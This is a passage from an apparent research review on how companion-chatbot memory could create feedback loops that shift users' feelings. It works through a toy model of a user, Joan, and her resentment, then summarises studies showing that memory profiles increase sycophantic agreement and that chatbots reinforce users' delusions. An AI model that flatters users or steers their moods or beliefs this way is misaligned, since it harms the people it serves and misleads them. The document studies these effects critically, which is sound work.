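Performative prediction is a related field that also studies models that alter the data they receive. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a customer may default on a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. They write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data produced by using a model with weights *θ*, and ask what happens if the bank keeps retraining its model on data that the previous version helped to produce.

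Their main theorem says that, for suitably well-behaved error measures, retraining settles on a stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how much the data change when the weights change, *β* measures how much the training signal changes when the data change, and *γ* measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their best values. If the data change too much, each round of retraining can shift the best values for the next round, so the weights may not settle.

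A stable model can have a larger error than an unstable one. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on the forecast. With *μ* = 0.2 and *ε* = 0.2, which their formula allows, a forecast of 75% is stable because it makes the true chance exactly 75%. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance to only 77%. This forecast is less accurate, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. In a survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning". Krueger and colleagues' tests are designed to detect steering.

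*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as two alternating steps: someone optimizes a model, and the distribution then shifts when the model goes into use. Between updates to a companion app's model, only the second step happens. Perdomo and colleagues' basic framework can't represent a distribution that keeps shifting while the model stays fixed, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution. Robin's weights are identical on Joan's first and tenth evenings, so the framework implies that the distribution is the same on both.

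Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop that assumption. In their version, the next distribution *d*′ depends on the current distribution *d* as well as on the model:

*d*′ = Tr(*d*; *θ*).

The distribution can now keep moving while the model stays the same. If the transition rule Tr brings any two distributions closer at each step, the distribution settles at a point that depends only on the model. Otherwise it may, for example, keep alternating between two states. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models, and uses music platforms as an example.

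Researchers in this field mostly study populations and ask whether retraining converges. Krueger and colleagues ask whether a system shifts its own inputs and whether a learner comes to exploit that shift. The two lines of work overlap, and Brown and colleagues' rule is the closest formal match to a companion app between updates. In Joan's case, *θ* stays constant and the state that changes is Joan together with the app's notes about her.

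### An illustrative model of the loop

A very small model shows how memory could turn a passing mood into a lasting one. Let *u* be the distance between Joan's current state and her usual one. If the subject is her resentment of Beth, *u* might be 0 in an ordinary week and 1 just after a bad quarrel. Let *m* be the same quantity as the app has recorded it. From one session to the next, they change as follows:

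*u*′ = 0.8*u* + *km*

*m*′ = (1 − 0.2 − *d*)*m* + 0.2*u*

The numbers are invented. The 0.8 means that, if nothing else happens, four fifths of Joan's departure from her usual state remains at the next session. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a memory system for AI companions from a company that makes such a companion, cites psychological models of mood with similar components. In those models, mood tends to return to a "home base", and "inertia" slows the return.

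The 0.2 in the second equation means the software replaces a fifth of its record with new information about Joan at each session. The letter *d* stands for any additional forgetting. The letter *k* measures how strongly the record pulls Joan through Robin's replies. It combines the record's effect on the replies with the replies' effect on Joan, so it is 0 if either effect is missing.

When *k* = 0, Joan's resentment shrinks by 20% per session and halves in about 3 sessions. For other values, look for a pattern in which *u* and *m* both grow or shrink by the same factor *λ* at every session. Replacing *u*′ with *λu* and *m*′ with *λm*, and setting *d* = 0, gives

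(*λ* − 0.8)*u* = *km* and (*λ* − 0.8)*m* = 0.2*u*.

Multiplying these together and canceling *um* gives (*λ* − 0.8)² = 0.2*k*. The larger solution, which determines what happens in the long run, is

*λ* = 0.8 + √(0.2*k*).

If *k* = 0.1, then *λ* ≈ 0.941. Joan's resentment still fades, but once the loop settles, each halving now takes about 11.5 sessions. If *k* = 0.25, then *λ* ≈ 1.024, and her resentment eventually grows by about 2.4% per session. Adding some forgetting (*d* = 0.1) lowers *λ* to about 0.979, so her resentment eventually fades again.

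The table starts from a single quarrel and an empty record, *u* = 1 and *m* = 0:

| *k* | *d* | Long-run change per session | *u* after 10 sessions | *u* after 30 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20% | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −5.9% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0 | +2.4% | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | −2.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

In the third row, Joan seems at first to be getting over the quarrel. Her resentment falls to about 0.59 by the sixth session, because the record starts empty and takes time to fill. It then climbs slowly and passes its original level around the thirtieth session, so someone who watched only the first week would see no problem.

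The threshold between fading and growth is where *λ* = 1, so that *u* and *m* stay constant. The second equation then gives (0.2 + *d*)*m* = 0.2*u*, or

*m* = *u*/(1 + *d*/0.2).

In the first equation, the push from Robin's replies must exactly replace what Joan loses by returning toward her usual state, so *km* = 0.2*u*. Substituting for *m* gives

*k* = 0.2(1 + *d*/0.2),

which is the same as *k* = 0.2 + *d*. Without extra forgetting the threshold is 0.2, and with *d* = 0.1 it is 0.3. This is why *k* = 0.25 leads to growth in one row and decline in the next. Forgetting works in this model because it keeps the record smaller than the mood it describes.

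*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) asks whether feedback corrects, maintains or amplifies a pattern. All three can happen here. A negative *k* would mean Robin uses the record to calm Joan down, perhaps by reminding her of the weekend when Beth helped her move house. With *k* = −0.1, her resentment after five sessions is 0.23, compared with 0.33 if memory has no influence. The same notes could therefore raise or lower her resentment, depending on how the model uses them.

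If Joan deletes the app's memory after the thirtieth session in the third row, *m* drops to 0 but *u* stays at 1.01, because deleting the record doesn't change how resentful she is. Her mood improves for several sessions, as it did after the original quarrel. But the app starts a new record at the next session, based on Joan as she is then, and the cycle repeats. If the app stopped using memory altogether, so that *k* became 0, her resentment would halve about every 3 sessions.

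The model leaves out a great deal. It reduces a friendship to one number and assumes that Joan always drifts back to the same usual state, although people can change permanently. It also assumes that nothing new happens to her after the quarrel and that she talks only to Robin. The growth in the third row has no upper limit, which can't be right for a human emotion.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a mathematical study of sycophantic chatbots, uses a nonlinear model instead. In this model, beyond a critical threshold, a user's belief can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional. A real loop might also level off at a new state, and a small reduction in *k* might then be too little to return the person to the earlier one. The linear model can show that a threshold might exist and that forgetting could raise it, but without measurements of *k* and the other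 constants, it can't show which side of the threshold any real user is on.

### Did the app follow Joan, misrecord her, or change her?

An investigator who finds a growing record of resentment in Joan's account has at least three explanations to consider:

| | Why the record grows | Does the record match Joan? | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app follows a change that began elsewhere | Beth really is behaving worse | Roughly, with a delay | *u* rises for outside reasons, and *k* = 0 |
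| The store distorts itself | The software selects or rewrites notes badly | No | *m* moves away from *u* |
| The app changes Joan | Robin's replies increase her resentment | It may match perfectly | *k* is above 0 |

If Beth starts canceling every week, Joan will complain more, and more complaints will end up in the notes. Robin's replies will also change, but only because Joan's life has. A timeline would show Joan's complaints and the notes about them increasing together, just as it would if Robin had caused the change.

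The two causes can also operate together. Suppose Beth's behavior adds 0.1 to Joan's resentment at every session. Without influence from memory, *u* settles at 0.5. With *k* = 0.1 and no extra forgetting, it settles at 1. Beth's behavior started the resentment, but half of it now depends on the loop, even though *k* is well below the threshold for growth.

The store can also become inaccurate even if Joan doesn't change. In ZifaMem, a session summary becomes a longer-term memory if the system rates its importance at 0.5 or more, or if the session included an emotional peak. A session in which Joan mentions a nice lunch with Beth might meet neither condition, while every quarrel qualifies. The store would then make their friendship look more quarrelsome than it is. Fang and colleagues deliberately favor emotional episodes because they want the companion to remember what mattered to the user.

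Some of the distortion may come from the character. If the software reads Robin's indignation on Joan's behalf as a sign of how Joan feels, the next note will overstate her anger. Fang and colleagues' design keeps its estimate of the user's mood separate from the character's mood, so that the character's mood can't change beliefs about the user. That seems a sensible precaution, but their experiments did not test the effect of this separation.

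An old record may also become wrong because Joan has changed. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for when an assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override what the user now asks for, without the user's permission. Joan might write that she has made up with Beth and wants help planning her birthday, and Robin might still steer the conversation toward Beth's faults. Robin would have failed to follow a change in Joan. The obvious remedy would be to correct the notes, though this would help much less if Joan had come to believe them.

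However, a distorted store can make an influence loop more likely. If each rewriting exaggerates the record by a tenth of its size, this has the same effect in the model as setting *d* to −0.1. The threshold for growth falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so a pull on Joan that would otherwise have faded could sustain itself.

Evidence from real conversations suggests that chatbots influence their users as well as follow them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the human and the chatbot influence each other fitted the data far better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the human.

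Mehta and colleagues estimated how strongly users and chatbots influenced each other and how quickly that influence faded. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved within about 0.5 of the chatbot's turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and took about 0.8 of the user's turns to halve. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the strongest on average and lasted longer, with a half-life of 2.5 turns, so a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to stay consistent with what it had already written. If the software turns such messages into notes, that consistency might extend into later sessions, but the study did not examine stored memory.

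The study also can't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. Chatbot messages helped predict what users said next, even after accounting for what the users had already said, but something outside the conversation could have driven both. The participants had donated their chats to a study of chatbot harms, so they are not typical users. The result makes a purely one-way explanation less plausible for these 19 people, but it is little evidence of how often the same thing happens to others.

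An experiment can control for outside causes by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a language model for advice every day for five days. One version used earlier conversations to personalize its replies, another used answers to a survey, and a third did not personalize at all. Several of the changes over the five days came mainly from repeated exposure to the chatbot rather than from personalization. Similarly, ten evenings with Robin might have changed how Joan talks about Beth even if the app had never kept a note.

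## Does stored context change the model's replies?

Talking to a chatbot may change people even if it keeps no notes, so the notes add their own influence only if they change the replies. If they don't, *k*, the record's pull on Joan in the small model of her resentment, is zero, and the memory store cannot sustain an influence loop, no matter how detailed it is.

Stored text clearly affects a model's replies, since a note about a cello exam makes the word "cello" more likely. It is less clear whether notes about a person make a model more likely to agree with her, including when she is in the wrong. Two studies from 2026 tested this by giving models the same messages with and without information about the person asking.

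### Personal advice with a memory profile

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks for anything they would normally ask one. The students each sent GPT 4.1 Mini an average of 90 queries in one continuous conversation. The researchers then used a language model to condense each conversation into a memory profile.

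For the advice test, the researchers took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had judged all ten posters to be in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the posts so that any of the students could plausibly have sent them, ended each with a version of "Was I wrong?", and gave them to five models. They used GPT-4o to classify the replies. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

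| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with the student's memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

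GPT 4.1 Mini's increase looks small partly because few of its replies contained criticism even without the profile. The profile cut the share of replies containing any criticism by more than half in all three models: from 27% to about 11% for GPT 4.1 Mini, from 70% to about 25% for Gemini, and from 64% to about 31% for Claude.

Surprisingly, a short profile had more effect on these models than the whole conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply. The experiment can't separate the effects of the profile and the instruction, so the 45 points measure their combined effect. This matters less for companion apps, which are likely to give the model similar instructions. Robin's system prompt, for example, includes an instruction to be a warm and loyal friend.

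Some of the effect may have nothing to do with the user. The researchers also filled the context window with unrelated conversations, generated by ChatGPT, about facts and writing tasks. These raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The first two increases are close to those from the students' own conversations. Llama's figures are the least reliable because it produced gibberish with 55% of the unrelated contexts and 38% of the real ones, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

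GPT 5.1 is an important exception because its result suggests that a model can receive a memory profile without becoming more agreeable. Even without a profile, though, 41% of its replies contained no criticism.

### Why matching someone's politics takes more information

Jain and colleagues also tested whether models mirror a user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation in the context window. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average.

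The researchers then had each model guess the student's politics from the conversation. The student rated the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), and a model that declined to guess scored 0. Each extra point was associated with a 0.20 increase in how closely Claude's explanations matched the student's views, and a 0.12 increase for GPT 4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate one was therefore associated with an increase of about 0.40 for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

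A likely reason is that a model can slant an explanation toward a student's views only if it can infer them. A student who spent two weeks asking about statistics software and recipes revealed little about those views, and a wrong guess could move the explanation further from them. A model doesn't need stored context to infer what a student who asks "Was I wrong?" wants to hear, because almost everyone who asks that hopes for a "no". Consistent with this, the study also found that how well a model understood a student's personality had no significant effect on how often it took the student's side.

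If the same is true of Robin, it could side with Joan against Beth while knowing very little about Joan, but it would need accurate notes on Joan's opinions about politics or religion to echo them.

### Matched profiles, mismatched profiles and science text

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, meaning agreement that endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If Beth really did forget Joan's birthday, for example, a friend who agrees that this was thoughtless is not being sycophantic.

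The test set contains 3,298 messages. Each is written to draw unwarranted agreement from a model and to fit one of 953 invented people. The set also lists what is wrong or doubtful about each claim, so an automated grader can judge whether a reply should have challenged the claim. The grader agreed with human judgments on about 92% of the examples the researchers checked.

The researchers tested 14 models under 13 conditions. In one of these the model received the message alone, and the other 12 placed a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of 32,000 tokens, or both before it. The main results, averaged over the models, were as follows:

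| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same person | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Science, mathematics and coding text | −1.45 points |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Profile of the same person, then science text | +2.42 points |
| Profile of the same person, then that person's conversation | +3.53 points |

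An increase of 6.97 percentage points is about one extra bad reply in every 14. The matched profile raised the rate for all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

The mismatched profile and the science text are controls. A different person's profile did not make models more agreeable, so the profile format alone does not explain the increase. The science text slightly lowered the rate, so input length does not explain it either. The content therefore seems to matter. However, personal conversation raised the rate even when it came from a different invented person, so personal talk in general may have a weaker effect, perhaps because a model picks up its tone.

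The profile also had less effect when 32,000 tokens separated it from the message. Science text alone lowered the rate by 1.45 points, while science text with a profile before it raised the rate by 2.42, so the profile contributed 3.87 points instead of 6.97. When the intervening text was the same person's conversation, the profile contributed only 1.82 points, possibly because the conversation already conveyed much of the same information. If an app puts its notes at the start of the context window, they may have the most influence when Joan first opens the app, before the evening's conversation separates them from the newest message. An app that inserts notes next to each new message would not have this decline.

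The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 45 points in Jain and colleagues' study, while no model gained more than 21.4 in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, which they describe as a stress test. Jain and colleagues used only ten scenarios, counted any reply without criticism as sycophantic, and told the model to personalize. Neither figure estimates how often a real app gives bad advice because of its notes.

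How a user words a message may matter more than the profile. Without any added context, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when the message signaled that the user did not want disagreement, and 14.0% when it signaled openness to it. This gap of about 20 points is almost three times the average effect of a matched profile. Joan could probably get a more balanced reply by asking Robin what she might be missing. But her memory store contains the line "Joan likes it when Robin takes her side", which might signal that she doesn't want disagreement even on evenings when her own messages don't. The experiment did not test stored preferences of this kind separately.

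### Why fixed prompts cannot show a loop

Bhattacharjee and colleagues fixed every profile, conversation and message before the test began. Each model gave one reply to each message, the grader scored it, and the trial ended. Nobody read the reply, so it could not change anybody. No software saved it to a memory store, and its quality did not affect the next message.

The experiment therefore measures only how a record affects a reply, which is one step of the influence loop, so it cannot determine *k* even if that effect is very large.

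An important advantage of the fixed prompts, though, is that the message is identical with and without the profile, so a consistent difference between the replies must come from the profile. If a simulated user had reacted to each reply, the conversations would soon have diverged, and the researchers could no longer have compared replies to the same message.

The students in Jain and colleagues' study had real conversations, so their histories may reflect two weeks of mutual influence. But the advice scenarios came afterwards and did not involve the students' own lives. Whether such replies change the people who receive them is a separate question.

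### Effects beyond agreement

A stored fact can change a reply without making it more flattering. In *DRIFTLENS*, a study from Amazon, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons models give for their advice. They selected 422 questions that have no single right answer and whose answers should not depend on who is asking. To imitate a stored memory, they put a short statement about the user, such as their age, occupation or disability, before each question.

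The researchers had a language model assign every step of the stated reasoning to a type of value. The broad types are social, practical, protective (preventing harm) and personal (inner experience). They then lined up the sequence of types with the sequence for the same question without the statement. One of their two scores is

drift = (lowest possible number of mismatches) / (number of steps in the longer sequence).

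Suppose a model's advice about a dispute at work has three steps, classified as protective, protective and practical. After a note about the user's age is added, the steps are classified as personal, social and practical. The first two of the three steps no longer match, so the drift is 2/3.

The statements about users produced significant drift in all four models tested, by about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations compared with the ordinary variation in answers. Meaningless additions such as extra punctuation produced no significant drift. The advice itself often remained plausible, so a user might not notice the drift, although human raters found the advice less helpful and more distracted. The study examined single replies and the models' written reasons, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer. Fang and colleagues treat the shifts as warning signs and don't claim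 they show harm.

The right way to reason about a dispute at work is hard to define. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by testing choices that have clearly better and worse options. The researchers gave models memories from the user's private life, along with professional tasks that required operating other software. In one scenario, the memory is that the user skims novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalog. A model affected by the memory might check the data quickly when the task needs a thorough check.

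Across eight models, irrelevant memories of this kind moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers revised each scenario over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible, so these results are deliberately extreme. When they gave models memories written for a different scenario, with no important words in common with the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%.

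The study offers an explanation that may apply to companion apps, though few of them manage product catalogs. Dabas and colleagues examined the intermediate numbers that Llama 3.3 computes before answering. A memory about the user's impatience shifted these numbers in the same direction as an explicit instruction to hurry. The other personality traits they tested gave similar results. In 66 scenarios where a memory had made a setting wrong, the researchers shifted the numbers back, and the correct setting returned in 49. At least in this model, then, a description of a user can act much like an instruction. The note that Joan likes it when Robin takes her side might act as an instruction to do so.

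The write step can make this worse. Dabas and colleagues also ran the memories through three widely used memory programs and found that the programs often dropped the personal context of a preference and stored it as a general rule. If Joan wanted support on one bad evening after a quarrel, a note that leaves out the evening and the quarrel gives the model no reason to limit that support to similar occasions.

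### Can the memory store distort itself?

In the studies so far, the stored text stayed the same while researchers measured its effect. Real memory software keeps rewriting its notes, which can cause memory drift, where errors or exaggerations in the record grow over time.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show how repeated summarizing can distort a stored preference. A user likes mildly spicy food. One summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the assistant eventually recommends wings made with one of the hottest peppers in the world. Each rewrite seems minor, but the final note is wrong. The paper's proposals for controlling this drift are untested.

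If each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, the total error after *T* rewrites is at most *Tε*. With *ε* = 0.02, the total error could reach 1 after fifty rewrites. The actual error could be far lower if some rewrites happen to correct earlier ones. Exaggeration could therefore build up this way, but the argument doesn't show that it usually does.

Lam and colleagues would measure the error by comparing the vectors of the current note and the original. This might miss the problem in their own example, since "likes mild spicy food" and "loves very spicy food" are about the same subject and could easily have similar vectors.

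*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of a different kind of memory, the lessons that software agents write for themselves from past tasks. In one experiment, the researchers used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it revise its lessons after each one. After repeated rounds, its accuracy had fallen to about 54%. When it instead summarized all the solutions in one update, its accuracy stayed at 100%. Because the solutions were the same in both cases, the repeated small revisions caused the drop.

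More recent models had the same difficulty when they could inspect, revise and delete their own memories. These are their scores on a longer series of puzzles:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

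Memory helped every model at first, then became less useful. After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it.

Zhang and colleagues identify several ways the lessons can go wrong, all of which could happen in Joan's notes. A model may combine cases that don't belong together, such as a quarrel with Beth and a bad day at work. It may drop the conditions under which a lesson applied, shortening "Joan felt taken for granted when Beth was forty minutes late" to "Joan felt taken for granted". It may also generalize too confidently from narrow examples, which is a risk here because Joan mostly opens the app after quarrels. Early summaries can then shape later ones, because the software reads the old note when it writes the new one.

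The parallel has limits. Puzzles have correct answers, while Joan's feelings about Beth can change from one evening to the next, so an app sometimes has to revise its notes. The puzzle experiments also measure lost accuracy in any direction, but the errors would have to exaggerate Joan's resentment to make an influence loop more likely in the small model. If the software blurred every strong feeling into something vague, rewriting would weaken the loop. None of these experiments establishes which happens with notes about people.

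### When someone undoes a persona edit

Suppose Joan deletes the line in Robin's backstory about not being able to stand people who turn up late. Robin's persona is then the same as before the line was added, but the store still holds memories from the weeks when the line applied. Tallam (2026) tested a similar situation in *Layered Mutability* with an assistant running on GPT-4.1 Mini.

The assistant began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favored quick, decisive answers, and let the assistant build up memories while users rewarded speed and confidence. He then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored how decisive the answers were on five difficult tasks, such as deciding how to handle a suspicious payment.

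| Description | Memories | Decisiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The edit had raised the score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after Tallam reversed it:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

About two thirds of the change therefore survived, even though anyone who read the assistant's description would have thought it was back to normal.

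The edit may not have caused the effect that remained. The memories described users who wanted speed and confidence, so they might have made an assistant more decisive even if it had never had the edited description. Tallam did not test such an assistant. The result still suggests that memories can outweigh a persona setting, which is relevant to Joan, but it is weaker evidence that the old persona persists through them. It also rests on only five tasks, one family of models, and scores from a model acting as judge.

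A later pilot by Tallam used models from two companies and measured, without a judge, how far the replies had moved in wording and meaning. The replies again stayed far from the originals after he restored the description, but this time the memories were 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the edit. Tallam acknowledges that he can't tell from the pilot whether the edit had a lasting effect or whether adding any text to the context window would have changed the replies.

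### From assistants to companion apps

None of the experiments in this section ran inside a companion app. The test of SiliconFriend, the research companion, mostly measured recall. The evidence about agreement comes from general-purpose models that received information about students or invented people.

Some features of companion apps could make the effect larger. Companion users probably talk about their feelings and relationships more than the students in Jain and colleagues' study did, and the study deliberately left romantic conflicts out of its advice scenarios. Companion personas also usually call for warmth and loyalty, which may lead the model to agree with the user. MemoryBank puts its portrait of the user into every prompt, so a companion built this way would rarely reply without some kind of profile.

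Other features of real apps could make the effect smaller. The researchers gave models tidy profiles that were sure to reach the context window, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues paired each profile with a message that suited it. A real app may retrieve the wrong note, or none. Its notes may also be too thin or muddled to have much effect, and a long conversation could weaken their influence further. A company could also train or instruct its character to disagree more.

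It is therefore reasonable to accept that stored context can make a companion's replies more agreeable, and to expect this with many models, but the size of the effect in any particular app is unknown. The same kind of profile raised GPT-4o Mini's rate by more than 21 points and barely affected Claude 4.6 Opus, so the choice of model could matter more to Joan than the number of notes the app keeps about her. In an app like Replika, which uses several models, she would struggle to tell which one had just answered her.

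## Does the user change in response?

A memory profile can make a reply more agreeable without affecting the person who reads it. Joan might roll her eyes when Robin takes her side, or enjoy it and forget it by morning. In both cases *k*, the record's effect on Joan, would be zero. An influence loop exists only if the replies change what a user later says, wants or believes, and some of that change lasts until the next conversation.

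The most direct test would be to switch on memory for a random half of a companion app's users and compare the two groups some weeks later. No such trial appears to have been published. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to three weeks of either Replika or an activity without AI, so it can't separate the effect of Replika's memory from the effects of its warmth or of having something to talk to every day. The best evidence about memory comes from other kinds of chatbot.

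### People say more to a chatbot that remembers

CareCall is a voice chatbot in South Korea that phones socially isolated adults once a week and chats with them for two or three minutes about their daily lives. Its developers added long-term memory in September 2022. After each call, the software summarizes what the person said about health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets, and gives the model those summaries on later calls.

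Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, analyzed 1,252 calls from 66 people who used the CareCall chatbot with long-term memory and 81 who used it without. Those whose chatbot had memory gave more detail about their health, and they disclosed more as it referred back to earlier calls more often. They also reacted more warmly to it as this continued. But some became less engaged when it kept asking about a chronic condition that would not change.

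In the terms used for auto-induced distributional shift, this looks like covariate shift, a change in what the user brings to the system. A chatbot that remembers a sore knee can ask about it, and most people will answer, so the change doesn't have to mean that people had come to trust CareCall. Such answers can still drive the loop because they go into the next summary. If Robin asks about Beth every evening, Joan will talk about Beth every evening, even when she had been thinking about something else.

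The two groups in the comparison were separate sets of people using a public service, so they may have differed in ways unrelated to memory. Public officials also monitored the calls and contacted people who seemed unwell, so users, unlike Joan, had a practical reason to report health problems.

A larger study of health calls is less informative than its size suggests. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,415 calls between patients and a phone agent made by Hippocratic AI, which employs most of the researchers. Each memory the agent mentioned was associated with 2.47 more minutes of call time. But longer calls also give the agent more chances to mention memories, and among calls that patients completed the figure fell to 0.54 minutes. Patients averaged only 1.05 calls each, so most had no earlier call for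 the agent to remember, and it used memories in only 250 calls. Memory use was not significantly associated with patient satisfaction.

### A month with memory switched on or off

The closest study to the ideal test is a four-week trial with a research chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults, nearly all of whom went on to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned 999 people to a version with memory and 997 to one without.

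The memory worked much like a companion app's. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarized facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice the chatbot had given, and anything it had claimed about itself. The software added these summaries to the system prompt, along with an instruction to use them. Participants whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 among those whose chatbot did not.

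Kirk and colleagues also randomized the topic and the chatbot's manner. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and half debated UK policy. The researchers controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations. Adding it made the chatbot warmer, more personal and more invested in the user, which they call "relationship-seeking", while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and detached.

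The table shows how much each choice changed the results. The figures are points on a scale from 0 to 100, except in the last row.

| Outcome | Memory or none | Warm or detached manner | Emotional or political topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot is | No significant effect | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| How engaging it is | No significant effect | +7.4 | No significant effect |
| How helpful it is | No significant effect | No significant effect | −4.3 |
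| More like a friend than a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| How conscious AI seems | +4.5 | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| Emotional health after a month | No significant effect | No significant effect | −0.06 standard deviations |

Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and AI seem slightly more conscious. Kirk and colleagues say that it also improved some other markers of the relationship, but they describe its effects as mostly null. Because the trial was large, this null result is more informative than most. The 95% confidence interval for memory's effect on seeing the chatbot as a friend runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points, well below the 14.5-point effect of a warm manner.

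Part of the reason may be that a warm chatbot seems to remember people even when it doesn't. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for personalization than those with a detached one. This fits Google DeepMind's five-day experiment, in which repeated contact often mattered more than personalization.

### What the memory trial left out

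This would be strong evidence against a large *k* if Kirk and colleagues had measured something like Joan's resentment of Beth. In the small model with *k* = 0.25, Joan would still have about 80% of her resentment after 20 sessions with memory, compared with about 1% without it. A trial with a thousand people in each group would be very unlikely to miss that difference.

The trial's published results concern liking, attachment, well-being and beliefs about AI. In tasks designed to measure the chatbot's influence, participants also discussed moral dilemmas with it every week, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues are reserving those results for a separate paper. Until that paper appears, the trial provides little evidence about whether memory helps a chatbot change someone's mind.

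The study also limited the loop by fixing when participants talked and the range of subjects, which are among the things a loop might change. Participants came back every weekday because the researchers paid them to, and they picked each day's subject from a list of 25. If someone discusses her health on Monday and her career on Tuesday, the app has few chances to draw on its memory of the same grievance. Joan, by contrast, decides when to open the app and what to talk about, and she mostly opens it after a quarrel.

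Averages can also conceal opposite effects. If memory helped the chatbot calm some people but stirred others up, the average could be close to zero even though *k* was zero for hardly anyone. Kirk and colleagues looked at how individuals changed, but in that analysis they compared warm with detached versions and emotional with political topics, not people with and without memory.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

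Experiments that vary the replies give better evidence that replies can change people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one, or none. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and none remembered earlier conversations because the researchers reset the chat history after each one.

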